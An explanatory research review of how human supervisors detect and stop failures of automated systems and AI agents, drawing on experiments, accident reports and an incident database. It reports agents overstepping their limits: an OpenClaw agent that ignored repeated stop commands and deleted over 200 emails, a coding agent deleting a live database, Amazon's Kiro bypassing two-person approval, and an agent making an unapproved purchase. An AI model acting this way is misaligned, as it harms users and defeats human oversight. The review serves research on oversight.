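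The specialists did much better when asked to settle disagreements. Huang and colleagues had AI agents check the same claims and submit evidence whenever they disagreed with the recorded answer. The specialist then decided which side had the better case. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. The agents also became more capable from round to round, so the specialists don't account for all of the improvement. But an expert judging a disagreement knows where to look and has something definite to evaluate, unlike an expert checking a long report that reads well throughout.

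Experts also catch large errors more often than small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four.

Professionals can review work effectively when they know independently what it should say. According to *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room can compare the draft with the conversation. Omissions, such as the ignored refund, may still be particularly hard to find because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

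### From planted errors to ordinary work

In nearly all these experiments, errors were far more common than a supervisor of a good agent would expect. A third of the programs in *Looks Fine to Me* had silent defects and another third failed visibly. Half of the assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were wrong. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so they would probably catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work than in these experiments. Anthropic's testers, who faced one dangerous command per session, caught a far smaller share, though their task was different.

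Other differences suggest that developers may catch more errors at work than participants did in these experiments. Participants had nothing to lose if the code was wrong, and one programmer in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and so got less effort. Participants also worked alone on unfamiliar problems, whereas a developer at work may know the project well and have colleagues who will read the same change. Later testing may still reveal a defect that they all miss.

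Records from real projects are more reassuring. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to the changes that introduced them and found that agent-written changes were not associated with a higher risk of defects than human-written ones. The study covered only changes that projects had accepted, so good reviewing may explain the result, but the agents may also have made few mistakes or been given easier jobs. Tracing bugs also misses defects that nobody has discovered.

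A short session can't show how reviewers change over months of working with an agent that is nearly always right. They might learn its typical errors or stop checking its work. The samples also contain few people with long careers. The average age in *Looks Fine to Me* was 25, and nobody in Kaufman and Murali's main experiment was older than 42, so neither provides much evidence about an engineer with 20 years' experience of the same system.

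Most of these studies also leave out false alarms. Dissanayake and colleagues gave every participant two correct programs but don't report how often people changed code that already worked. So the advanced programmers may have been better at telling good code from bad, or they may have been more willing to change code. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) plans an experiment that should help separate these explanations, because it will count both the false alarms developers raise and the defects they find when reviewing agent-written changes.

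## Accidents in which a qualified person was watching

Accidents show what trained people did when lives or large sums of money were at stake, whereas participants in experiments lose little if they miss an error. Investigators can sometimes time the supervisors' actions to a fraction of a second. In the four cases below, supervision broke down at different steps, from looking at the failure to making a stop command take effect.

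### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the timeline of the crash from the car's sensors and cameras.

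| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | Speeds up towards 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Has a clear line of sight but is looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, about 243 feet from the point of impact | Is still looking down, when an attentive driver would normally be scanning this part of the road |
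| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds off braking for one second | Is still looking down |
| 1 | Is still holding off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Has not yet reacted |
| 0.02 | Is travelling at 39 mph | Begins to steer |

The danger was visible for several seconds before the operator looked up, and she tried to avoid it too late to make any difference. She had failed at the first step, which was to watch the road. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

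Lack of training doesn't explain the operator's lapse. She had completed a three-week course, which included practice with motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians. She had since supervised the car on the same route 73 times, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB ruled out driving experience and knowledge of the system as factors, and described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Other operators also broke the rule against phones. Uber rarely checked its videos of operators, but it caught 18 operators using phones in the 11 months to February 2018.

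An attentive operator with the same skills would probably have prevented the death or at least hit the pedestrian at a lower speed. The NTSB estimated that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. That is a short time, since drivers in takeover studies needed about 2.7 seconds on average even after the car alerted them. But Uber's operators should be faster than those drivers, because Uber required them to keep their hands and foot hovering over the controls.

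The estimate also looks cautious. With the braking force that police measured at the site, a car going 44 mph stops in about 70 feet, a distance it covers in 1.1 seconds at that speed. An operator who saw the pedestrian when the car left the curve might therefore have had nearly three seconds before it was too late to stop.

Uber relied almost entirely on the operator to prevent a collision. About five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second person in each car. The software delayed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, and it did not warn the operator when the delay began. Uber had also turned off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because it and Uber's system interfered with each other. In Volvo's simulation, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and cut the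 impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. An automatic response might therefore have saved the pedestrian even with the same distracted operator.

### Patriot missile batteries in 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires at those it classifies as threats. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it misclassified friendly aircraft in two incidents that killed three people, according to Kahn and colleagues. In a third friendly-fire incident, someone mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system.

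Once Patriot identifies a target, an operator could in principle notice that the identification is wrong. In automatic mode, the system then fires unless a person halts it. In semi-automatic mode, it presents the target and waits for a person to order the attack. In some of the 2003 incidents, an operator using semi-automatic mode confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified target.

Kahn and colleagues give no clock times and describe no attempt to call off an attack, so the operators apparently didn't recognise the error in time. They had looked at the target and made a decision about it without correctly understanding what it was.

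The Army had encouraged Patriot operators to trust the system. Its 2002 guidance made automatic mode the default, because operators have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had added to operators' confidence. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, blamed a series of human and machine failures. It found that the displays, software and operating rules did not suit the mission.

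Better training might have helped here more than in Tempe, since an operator trained to question the system's classifications might have held fire. But people who identify a target by hand use much the same evidence as the software: the target's position, speed, electronic emissions and response to an identification signal. If that evidence was misleading, even a skilled operator would have needed another source of information and time to check it.

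Relying more on human judgement can also introduce errors. The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job to Patriot, but the Navy trained its crews to make more of the decisions. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian ships, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

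### Knight Capital's trading software

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software kept trading after it had filled its customers' orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's enforcement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers in the preceding days and missed the last one. The new code reused a setting that, on the eighth server, switched on an abandoned program called Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

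The first sign came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began emailing staff about an error labeled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw unusually large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. The faulty orders continued for about 45 minutes. The SEC does not say when the firm decided to stop them.

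Knight's staff noticed quickly that something was wrong but were slow to find the cause. The account collected trades from several sources, so the staff couldn't easily tell where the trades had come from. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not show the account's limit and became inaccurate when trading was heavy.

While searching for the fault, the engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse, because the old program then handled orders on those servers too. Reversing the latest change is a natural step for an experienced engineer, so a sensible habit may have increased the loss.

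The staff could have disconnected the system from the market first and looked for the fault afterwards. But the SEC found that Knight had given its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting it without good reason would also have been costly, since the system handled about 1% or more of all trading in listed US shares. A clear rule could have spared the staff from weighing that cost during an emergency.

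If the losses built up evenly, a skilled and decisive supervisor who disconnected the system after five minutes could have prevented most of them, roughly $410 million. The account would still have exceeded its $2 million limit. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others. At an even pace, those positions would have passed the limit in less than a second, so only an automatic control could have enforced it.

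The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, so the order is the regulator's account, which was not tested at trial.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an AI agent running on her Mac mini, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. Willison (2026) reproduces her explanation of what went wrong and a screenshot of her messages to the agent.

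The same approach had been working on what Yue called her "toy inbox". Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of a session to make room for more. She said the agent lost her original instruction during compaction. It then began deleting emails without asking.

At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to delete emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended the program. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails by then.

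Yue noticed the problem, understood it and ordered a stop within about a minute. Her command then had no effect for roughly two minutes or more, until she reached the computer. Most of the known delay was therefore in the last term of the stopping-time formula, the time a command takes to work. Knowing that she had to end the program at the computer might have saved a couple of minutes, while being better at spotting bad deletions would have made little difference.

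Knowing how agents fail could have helped her much more before she started. A message asking an agent to stop works only if the agent reads and obeys it, whereas ending the program does not depend on the agent's cooperation. An agent without permission to delete emails could have lost the instruction without doing harm. The earlier success with the test inbox was weak evidence that the real job would be safe, because that inbox was apparently too small to trigger the compaction that caused the trouble.

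Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her*. That seems a fair description of the setup, but someone in her job would be expected to know more about AI failures than most users. Evidently, people with such knowledge don't always apply it to everyday tasks.

The screenshot supports Yue's account of the ignored commands. Her explanation that compaction removed the instruction is plausible, but it rests on her own statement. People close to an accident can be wrong about its cause. The operator in Tempe told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed that she hadn't.

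### How often people had no chance to stop the agent

Four well-known cases can't show which kinds of breakdown are common. Wang and colleagues looked for patterns in two public databases of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for records involving agents, removed duplicates and checked the remaining 950 against news reports and other sources. They kept 695 in which a deployed agent had caused harm or failed in its dealings with people.

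The study defines an agent broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants, so it separates out 242 high-autonomy incidents, in which the agent took the lead and acted on its own decisions. It then sorts the full set of incidents into 12 types of failure, and one incident can belong to several. Five of the types concern a supervisor's ability to see, stop or repair a failure.

| What went wrong | All 695 incidents | 242 high-autonomy incidents |
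| --- | --- | --- |
| The user couldn't tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next | 38 | 19 |
| Nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people | 152 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop it in time | 60 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the agent or hand over to a person, without success | 42 | 17 |
| The people affected couldn't undo the harm or get it put right | 42 | 20 |

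Wang and colleagues group missing checkpoints with actions that were too fast to stop in their third type, so at most 60 incidents (8.6%) were placed there because a checkpoint was missing. In one, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after receiving a deceptive request, and nobody had to approve the export. In another, a coding agent took about nine seconds to delete a company's live database and its backups.

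The number of agents that carried on after a user objected is also uncertain, but it is at most 42 (6%) under the fourth type, which also includes failed handovers to a person. Of these 42 incidents, 25 involved low autonomy, often a chatbot that persisted with unwanted behaviour. The other 17 involved high autonomy, and include Yue's and one in which an Australian telecommunications company's program kept sending out technicians while staff tried to stop it.

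Among the high-autonomy incidents, cases where people had no real chance to act were about three times as common as cases where they tried to intervene and failed. If that pattern holds more generally, a pause before risky actions would help in more cases than a better stop button. But a pause is useful only if the agent can't avoid it. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It then caused an outage of about 13 hours in mainland China.

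The sorting seems reliable, since two researchers independently classified a fifth of the incidents and agreed closely. But when the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 incidents.

Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends critically on how an organisation sets up an agent, and not only on the underlying model. Individual cases support this. For example, OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs without permission, which an agent that could only list egg prices could not have done. The incident counts are weaker support, because most high-autonomy incidents are recent and involve different products from the earlier ones. The counts also include no comparison between expert supervisors and beginners, so they can't be used to measure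 how much skill helped.

### What accident reports leave out

Failures that someone catches in time usually leave no public record. About 19 minutes before the Tempe crash, the car warned the operator that its automated system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The handover appears in an accident report only because, later in the same trip, she noticed the pedestrian too late.

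Before the fatal crash, Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. These figures don't show how often an operator stepped in and prevented a collision. In one of the other four incidents, an operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Uber's records list this as a crash, although the operator may have prevented something worse.

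To calculate how often supervisors miss failures, researchers need to know how many they catch:

miss rate = failures missed ÷ (failures missed + failures caught)

Accident reports include some of the failures that supervisors missed but almost none of the ones they caught, so they don't show how often supervisors miss failures. Ten accidents could mean that supervisors missed ten failures out of 20 or ten out of 10,000.

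The same gap makes it hard to judge the value of expertise. Suppose there are 1,000 failures. Experts are supervising during 900 of them and miss 10%, while beginners are supervising during the other 100 and miss 30%. If every miss leads to an accident, experts are watching in 90 of the 120 accidents, even though they are a third as likely to miss a failure. A long list of accidents with experts in charge could simply reflect that organisations put experts in charge of dangerous work.

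Hindsight also makes warning signs look more obvious than they were. Knight had not designed its 97 emails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, but the emails seem impossible to overlook once you know that Power Peg caused the loss. Whether the staff should have noticed them depends partly on how many similar emails arrived on mornings when nothing was wrong.

Tests done after an accident can have the same problem. Four days after the Tempe crash, a police officer driving towards the site could see from 637 feet away a colleague who was standing in for the pedestrian. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew that someone would be there. The test is good evidence that the operator could have seen the pedestrian, but it is not good evidence of how soon an attentive driver would have noticed her at normal speed.

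Wang and colleagues warn that public databases may over-represent severe harm, consumer products and events that English-language journalists reported, while failures that companies catch internally rarely appear. The databases also don't record how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether there was a checkpoint.

Companies could collect some of the missing data themselves. When Uber's operators took over from the car, a tablet prompted them to record whether the situation had been potentially hazardous. Comparing those records with the crashes would give a rough idea of how often operators caught dangerous failures, though it would omit failures that operators missed but that happened to cause no harm.

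## Displays, alarms and training tested on operators of automation

The operator in Tempe wasn't watching the road, Knight's engineers misread the fault, and Yue's order to stop had no effect, so no single remedy would have prevented all three accidents. Automation researchers have mostly tested remedies that target one or two of the supervisor's steps, more often on students than on professionals.

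Many of the remedies try to get people to look. Wickens writes the four influences on where people look as a sum:

chance of looking at a display = salience − effort + expectancy + value

An alarm makes a failure more salient, and a better screen layout reduces the effort of checking for one. Training that includes failures raises operators' expectation of seeing one, and holding operators responsible for misses raises the value of looking. A remedy that changes one of these factors may do little if another stays very low. After weeks without a failure, the low factor is usually the expectation of seeing one.

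### Moving the display

In the early experiments on complacency, the automated gauges were at the edge of the screen and the manual tasks were in the middle, so people might have missed failures simply because of where the gauges were. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) tested this in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* by putting the gauges in the centre. Twelve non-pilots did two other tasks by hand while the computer monitored the gauges. For six of them, the computer caught a constant 87.5% of the faults. For the other six, the rate alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%.

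The people with the steady computer still monitored it poorly, unlike those with the variable one. The experiment shows that the central position doesn't prevent the problem, but with only six people in each group, it can't rule out a small benefit.

*The performance and workload effects of task relocation during automation* describes a related test with eleven qualified pilots. The researchers moved an automated targeting display closer to or further from the display for monitoring the aircraft's systems, which does a similar job. They expected the pilots to do best when the two displays were close together, but the results did not confirm this.

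These results are not surprising. A permission prompt already appears in front of the engineer, so looking at it takes almost no effort, and a designer can't reduce that effort much further.

### Giving the task back for a while

Another remedy is to have the operator do the automated task by hand for a short time. One experiment tested this in three half-hour sessions of the same kind of flight simulation. In the middle of the second session, one group had to monitor the engine gauges themselves for ten minutes before the computer took over again. In another group, only participants who had been missing too many failures got the task back. A control group left the gauges to the computer throughout.

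All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that could get the task back detected significantly more failures than before, even though the computer was monitoring again. The improvement appeared in the remaining 40 minutes, and the experiment doesn't show how long it would last.

Ten minutes of manual work may help at more than one step. It makes people look at the gauges and reminds them that faults occur, and it may also refresh their knowledge of the system's current state. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined studies from 2000 to 2025 of systems that shift work between people and machines. These systems reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance, but the studies covered many ways of sharing work, not only briefly returning a monitored task to a person.

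This requires time spent on manual work, here 10 of the 90 minutes. A storage engineer could spend that time typing some of the day's deletion commands. But the engineer must still be able to do the work by hand, and people supervising an agent outside their own field often can't.

Returning the task only to operators who miss failures saves time, but those operators first have to be identified. The researchers could do this because they had created the failures themselves, and an employer would have to plant failures to do the same.

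### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so its designer has to choose one threshold. A low threshold catches more failures but produces many false alarms, so people learn to ignore it. A likelihood alarm has several levels, such as "OK", "possibly too high" and "too high", and leaves more of the choice of threshold to the operator.

Suppose an automatic alarm checks 10,000 of an agent's actions, of which 100 are failures, with a sensitivity (d′) of 3. If the designer weighs a miss and a false alarm equally, the alarm catches 49 failures and gives 12 false alarms, so 80% of its alerts are real. If the designer lowers the threshold until the alarm catches 93 failures, it gives 661 false alarms and only 12% of its alerts are real. A graded alarm can use both thresholds. It marks 61 actions as "probably wrong", including 49 failures, and another 693 as "possibly wrong", including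 44 failures.

The engineer can then act on the first kind of alert at once and check the second kind when time allows. But checking all 693 of the second kind, at 33 seconds each, would take more than six hours. If the engineer ignores them, the graded alarm catches no more than the strict one.

Experiments on graded alarms have had mixed results. In an early experiment, people steered a target while monitoring four numbers, and graded alarms in colour or synthetic speech helped them divide their attention without necessarily adding to their workload. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), two experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey with colleagues also favoured graded alarms over on-off ones. But when people used an aid to judge whether a picture contained more blue or orange dots, Bartlett and McCarley found that none of the three formats they tried (a numerical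 rating, odds such as 39 to 1, and a percentage) improved people's use of the aid.

The results may differ because people in the successful experiments had another task to do at the same time. A graded alarm helps people decide when to switch tasks, a decision that someone with only one task doesn't have to make. If this explanation is right, graded alarms should help an engineer who supervises several agents more than one who reviews a single queue.

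### Showing the machine's confidence

A decision aid can also display a confidence level for each recommendation. McGuirl and Sarter tested this in 2006 with pilots responding to ice forming on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the current confidence level followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. But many who saw it rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

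In that experiment, rejecting all low-confidence advice was a good policy, because such advice was right only 25% of the time. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a test with less extreme accuracy rates. In it, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. An aid recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and they learned that it was right 90% of the time when highly confident and 60% when somewhat confident.

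The confidence information did not improve the students' overall accuracy. When confidence was lower, they caught more of the wrong recommendations but also rejected more of the correct ones, and they took longer. Their d′ did not change significantly between the two confidence levels.

The label could not help much by itself because advice that is right 60% of the time is better than the alternative, so a student who knew nothing else should have accepted it every time. The label could have helped only by prompting students to examine the less certain advice more effectively, but apparently they mostly just trusted that advice less. An AI agent's stated confidence would be useful for deciding what to reject only if it were accurate and sometimes low enough to make rejection the better choice.

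### Showing the machine's reasoning

In this research, transparency means showing what an automated system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. In the vehicle experiment, every student completed half of the missions with a simple display and half with a more transparent one. The transparent display showed the aid's scores for each vehicle on travel time, fuel and risk of discovery, and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. If the aid had not accounted for the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its chart.

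With the transparent display, students' sensitivity rose by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. They also made correct decisions faster and found the work slightly easier. But the gain in sensitivity came almost entirely from accepting more of the correct advice. Students caught no more of the wrong advice, although the evidence was on the screen, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid.

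The display reduced false alarms, where people reject good advice, but did not change hits, where they reject bad advice. This helps people who reject good advice too often, but a supervisor who already approves 97% of an agent's requests has little to gain from it.

Students may have missed the errors because finding a missing symbol means comparing the chart with the map, and a detailed chart can look convincing even to someone who hasn't compared them. The aid also made harmless errors on some missions where its advice was right, so a student who spotted an error still had to work out whether it mattered.

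In experiments reported in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), more transparency did not make decisions more accurate. It led people to check the automation less and removed the extra time they took over high-risk missions. The researchers counted faster decisions and less checking as benefits, but both could be harmful when a supervisor's job is to catch rare errors.

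Letting people choose when to see the extra information doesn't seem to help either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), participants asked for it on 41% of missions. They asked more often when a mission seemed difficult but not when a wrong decision was riskier, and their accuracy did not improve. In this experiment, the extra information did not improve accuracy even when everyone received it, though it did when the researchers pooled their results so far.

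Reviews of the wider research disagree. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) suggests that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate without slowing them down. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. With so few studies, there could still be a real but variable benefit. An average also mixes very different displays, and it is little evidence of whether people catch more errors unless the studies measured that separately.

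The most encouraging result comes from a display that shows the situation itself. In the air traffic experiment Wickens describes, the aid's first bad recommendation sent an aircraft towards a third aircraft. A normal radar screen shows aircraft from above, so conflicts between climbing and descending aircraft are hard to see. Half of the participants also had a side view showing altitude.

The side view improved routine performance a little and greatly reduced the harm from the aid's first failure. Participants who had it could also answer more questions about aircraft positions. Wickens sees this as a possible "free lunch", because the aid still gives its full benefit when it is right.

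The student experiments and the air traffic experiment may have produced different results because their displays showed different things. The students saw the aid's own calculation, including its mistakes, while the controllers saw the third aircraft in the way. Similarly, an agent's explanation of a deletion command could repeat the error that produced the command, while a list of the files to be deleted could show that the customer records were among them. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of display directly, so this is only a plausible explanation.

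*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, also tested transparent displays on professionals. In it, 34 ship navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The vehicle study cites this work among several experiments with experts that generally supported transparency. The mixed results from students therefore don't show that transparency fails with skilled people, who may know better than students which part of a display to check.

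### Deciding before seeing the answer

A designer can also withhold the machine's answer until the person has thought about the problem, an approach researchers call cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people. In the first, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. In the second, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they requested it.

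People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than with designs that only showed the suggestion and an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more, so those who most needed help may have gained least.

The participants were not professionals working in their own field. Experts might benefit more because they are better able to form their own opinion, but they may also be less willing to accept the delay.

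Cognitive forcing could mean that the storage engineer chooses the folder that holds the test data before seeing the agent's command. The software could then compare that folder with the path in the command, so the engineer wouldn't have to notice the difference. If choosing the folder added 20 seconds to a 33-second review, the engineer could review about 68 actions an hour instead of 108. That slowdown is acceptable for a few dangerous actions, but not for every command.

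### Training with failures

Seeing automation fail changes what people expect of it in a way that being told it can fail does not. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two approaches in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke, identified the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check all of this against the system's own readings.

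The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults in training. In the test that followed, it worked correctly for nine faults and stayed silent for the tenth.

| Aid's failure in the test | Students who had only been warned | Students who had seen missed alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First missed alarm | 80% failed to notice the fault | 18.2% failed to notice |
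| Second missed alarm | 22.2% failed to notice | 18.2% failed to notice |
| Wrong diagnosis | About 74% followed it | About 74% followed it |

The first row shows the largest effect of any remedy in this section, though it comes from a test of about 20 people. Students who had seen missed alarms also checked the system about a third more often while the aid reported nothing wrong. The second row shows that the other group learned the same thing from one failure during the test, but in a real plant or a company's storage system, that first failure might be the disaster.

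But training with missed alarms did not help people catch wrong diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check more often when the aid gave no alarm. People apparently learn to distrust the particular function they saw fail. An engineer who saw an agent invent a file name in training may therefore check file names but still trust an agent's report that the job is finished.

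Students needed to check the readings to catch the wrong diagnosis, but checking was not always enough. On earlier faults, students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But a fifth of the students who accepted it had looked at every reading needed to disprove it. More failures in training might make people check more readings without helping them understand what they see.

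In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed and whether they had seen it fail before. Earlier failures affected people's behaviour more than time spent with the aid did. This is encouraging for training, since a few bad experiences can apparently offset many good ones, but a laboratory session can't show whether the effect lasts through months of reliable service.

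Skitka compared three kinds of training for students. Those who learned about the typical errors people make with automation followed, on average, 2.59 of the computer's six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who were told only that they could check the computer. Telling students that they must check every instruction did not significantly help, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one.

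Explaining the automation's errors to operators helped them with wrong advice but not with missed alarms, while experiencing missed alarms helped only with missed alarms, which suggests combining the two in training. But the explanation did not help flight crews, and none of these experiments tested the effect of experiencing failures on professionals.

### Planting errors among real cases

Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags and tell screeners afterwards whether they spotted the weapons. An employer could similarly plant faulty actions among an agent's real ones, as long as approving a planted action doesn't execute anything harmful. This keeps supervisors expecting failures throughout the job and gives them feedback that real errors rarely provide.

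Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are failures and the supervisor's d′ is 3. A supervisor who minimises the total number of misses and false alarms would catch only about 2 of the 10. If the employer adds 200 planted failures that are just as hard to recognise, failures make up about 2% of the actions. The criterion that minimises errors then falls from 2.3 to 1.3, and the supervisor catches about 6 of the 10 real failures. False alarms rise from about 1 to 27, and reviewing the planted actions takes nearly two hours at 33 seconds each.

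An employer can also use the planted failures to estimate the supervisor's hit rate. With 200 planted failures, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. It would be about 30 points with only the 10 real failures, even if someone later found all 10.

This calculation assumes that supervisors can't tell planted errors from real ones and care equally about finding both. If every planted command deletes something, supervisors may learn to look for deletions and overlook a changed permission. The closest experimental evidence comes from Wolfe and colleagues, whose only successful remedy for missed rare targets was to give searchers bursts of frequent targets with feedback. Their participants were volunteers, not working screeners.

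### Accountability and a second person

Employers often respond to missed failures by holding someone accountable for them. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer errors when they had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In Skitka's other experiments, students who felt that the computer had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors. Accountability therefore seems to give people more reason to check when they would otherwise leave checking to the machine.

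Making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect in a study by Mosier and colleagues. One possible reason is that pilots already know they are responsible for their passengers, so an experimenter can add little to that sense of responsibility. The same may be true of a senior engineer who is responsible for customer records. Accountability may still help where an engineer would otherwise bear almost none of the loss, but it can't give anyone more time or better information.

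Adding a second person did not significantly reduce missed events in Skitka's experiment, which compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the computer failed to announce, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time.

The second person was also doing multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other work, so the experiment didn't test a full-time second watcher. But people often make less effort in groups. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as they did alone.

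A calculation that assumes independent misses would be more likely to be right if two people reviewed the same work separately, without knowing each other's decisions. That would double the reviewing time, and two engineers with the same training might still overlook the same subtle error.

### How much time the remedies need

Several of these remedies work only if the operator has time to use them. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds for each vehicle decision. Those with 12 seconds used the aid less accurately. A transparent display improved accuracy but did not offset the effect of time pressure.

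Detailed explanations, having the supervisor decide before seeing the answer, and a separate second review therefore suit permission prompts and finished work, where the supervisor has seconds or minutes to act. Failure training, planted errors and periods of manual work happen in advance or between real actions, so they could also help someone watching a running agent notice a failure sooner, as an alarm can. None of these measures shortens the time a stop command takes to work.

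| Remedy | Step it targets | Size of effect | People tested | Known or likely cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Display in the centre | Look | Did not prevent missed failures | 12 non-pilots; 11 pilots in a related test | Screen space |
| Task returned for ten minutes | Look, understand | Significantly more failures detected afterwards | Participants in a flight simulation | A ninth of the session spent on manual work |
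| Graded alarm | Look, decide | Better than an on-off alarm in some experiments; no gain from graded advice in others | Laboratory participants | Many weak alerts to check |
| Stated confidence | Decide | No net gain for students; less reliance on wrong advice among pilots | Students, pilots | Correct advice rejected |
| Display of the machine's reasoning | Understand | Sensitivity up 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, but no more wrong advice caught | Mostly students | More agreement and sometimes less checking |
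| Display of the situation itself | Notice, understand | Large reduction in the harm from a first failure | 48 people with air traffic control experience | Another display to build and read |
| Own decision first | Understand, decide | Less reliance on wrong suggestions | 199 people in a general task | Time, and users dislike it |
| Missed alarms in training | Look | Unnoticed first failures down from 80% to 18% | Engineering students | Training time; no help with wrong diagnoses |
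| Explanation of typical errors | Look, decide | Wrong instructions followed down from 3.84 to 2.59 of six; no effect on flight crews | Students, flight crews | Training time |
| Planted errors | Look, decide | From 2 to 6 of 10 real failures caught, by calculation only | Volunteers, in related experiments on rare targets | False alarms and reviewing time |
| Accountability | Look | Fewer errors among students; no significant effect on pilots | Students, pilots | Time spent justifying decisions |
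| Second person | Look, notice | No significant effect | Students | Up to twice the staff |

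## Approval and review screens tested with AI agents

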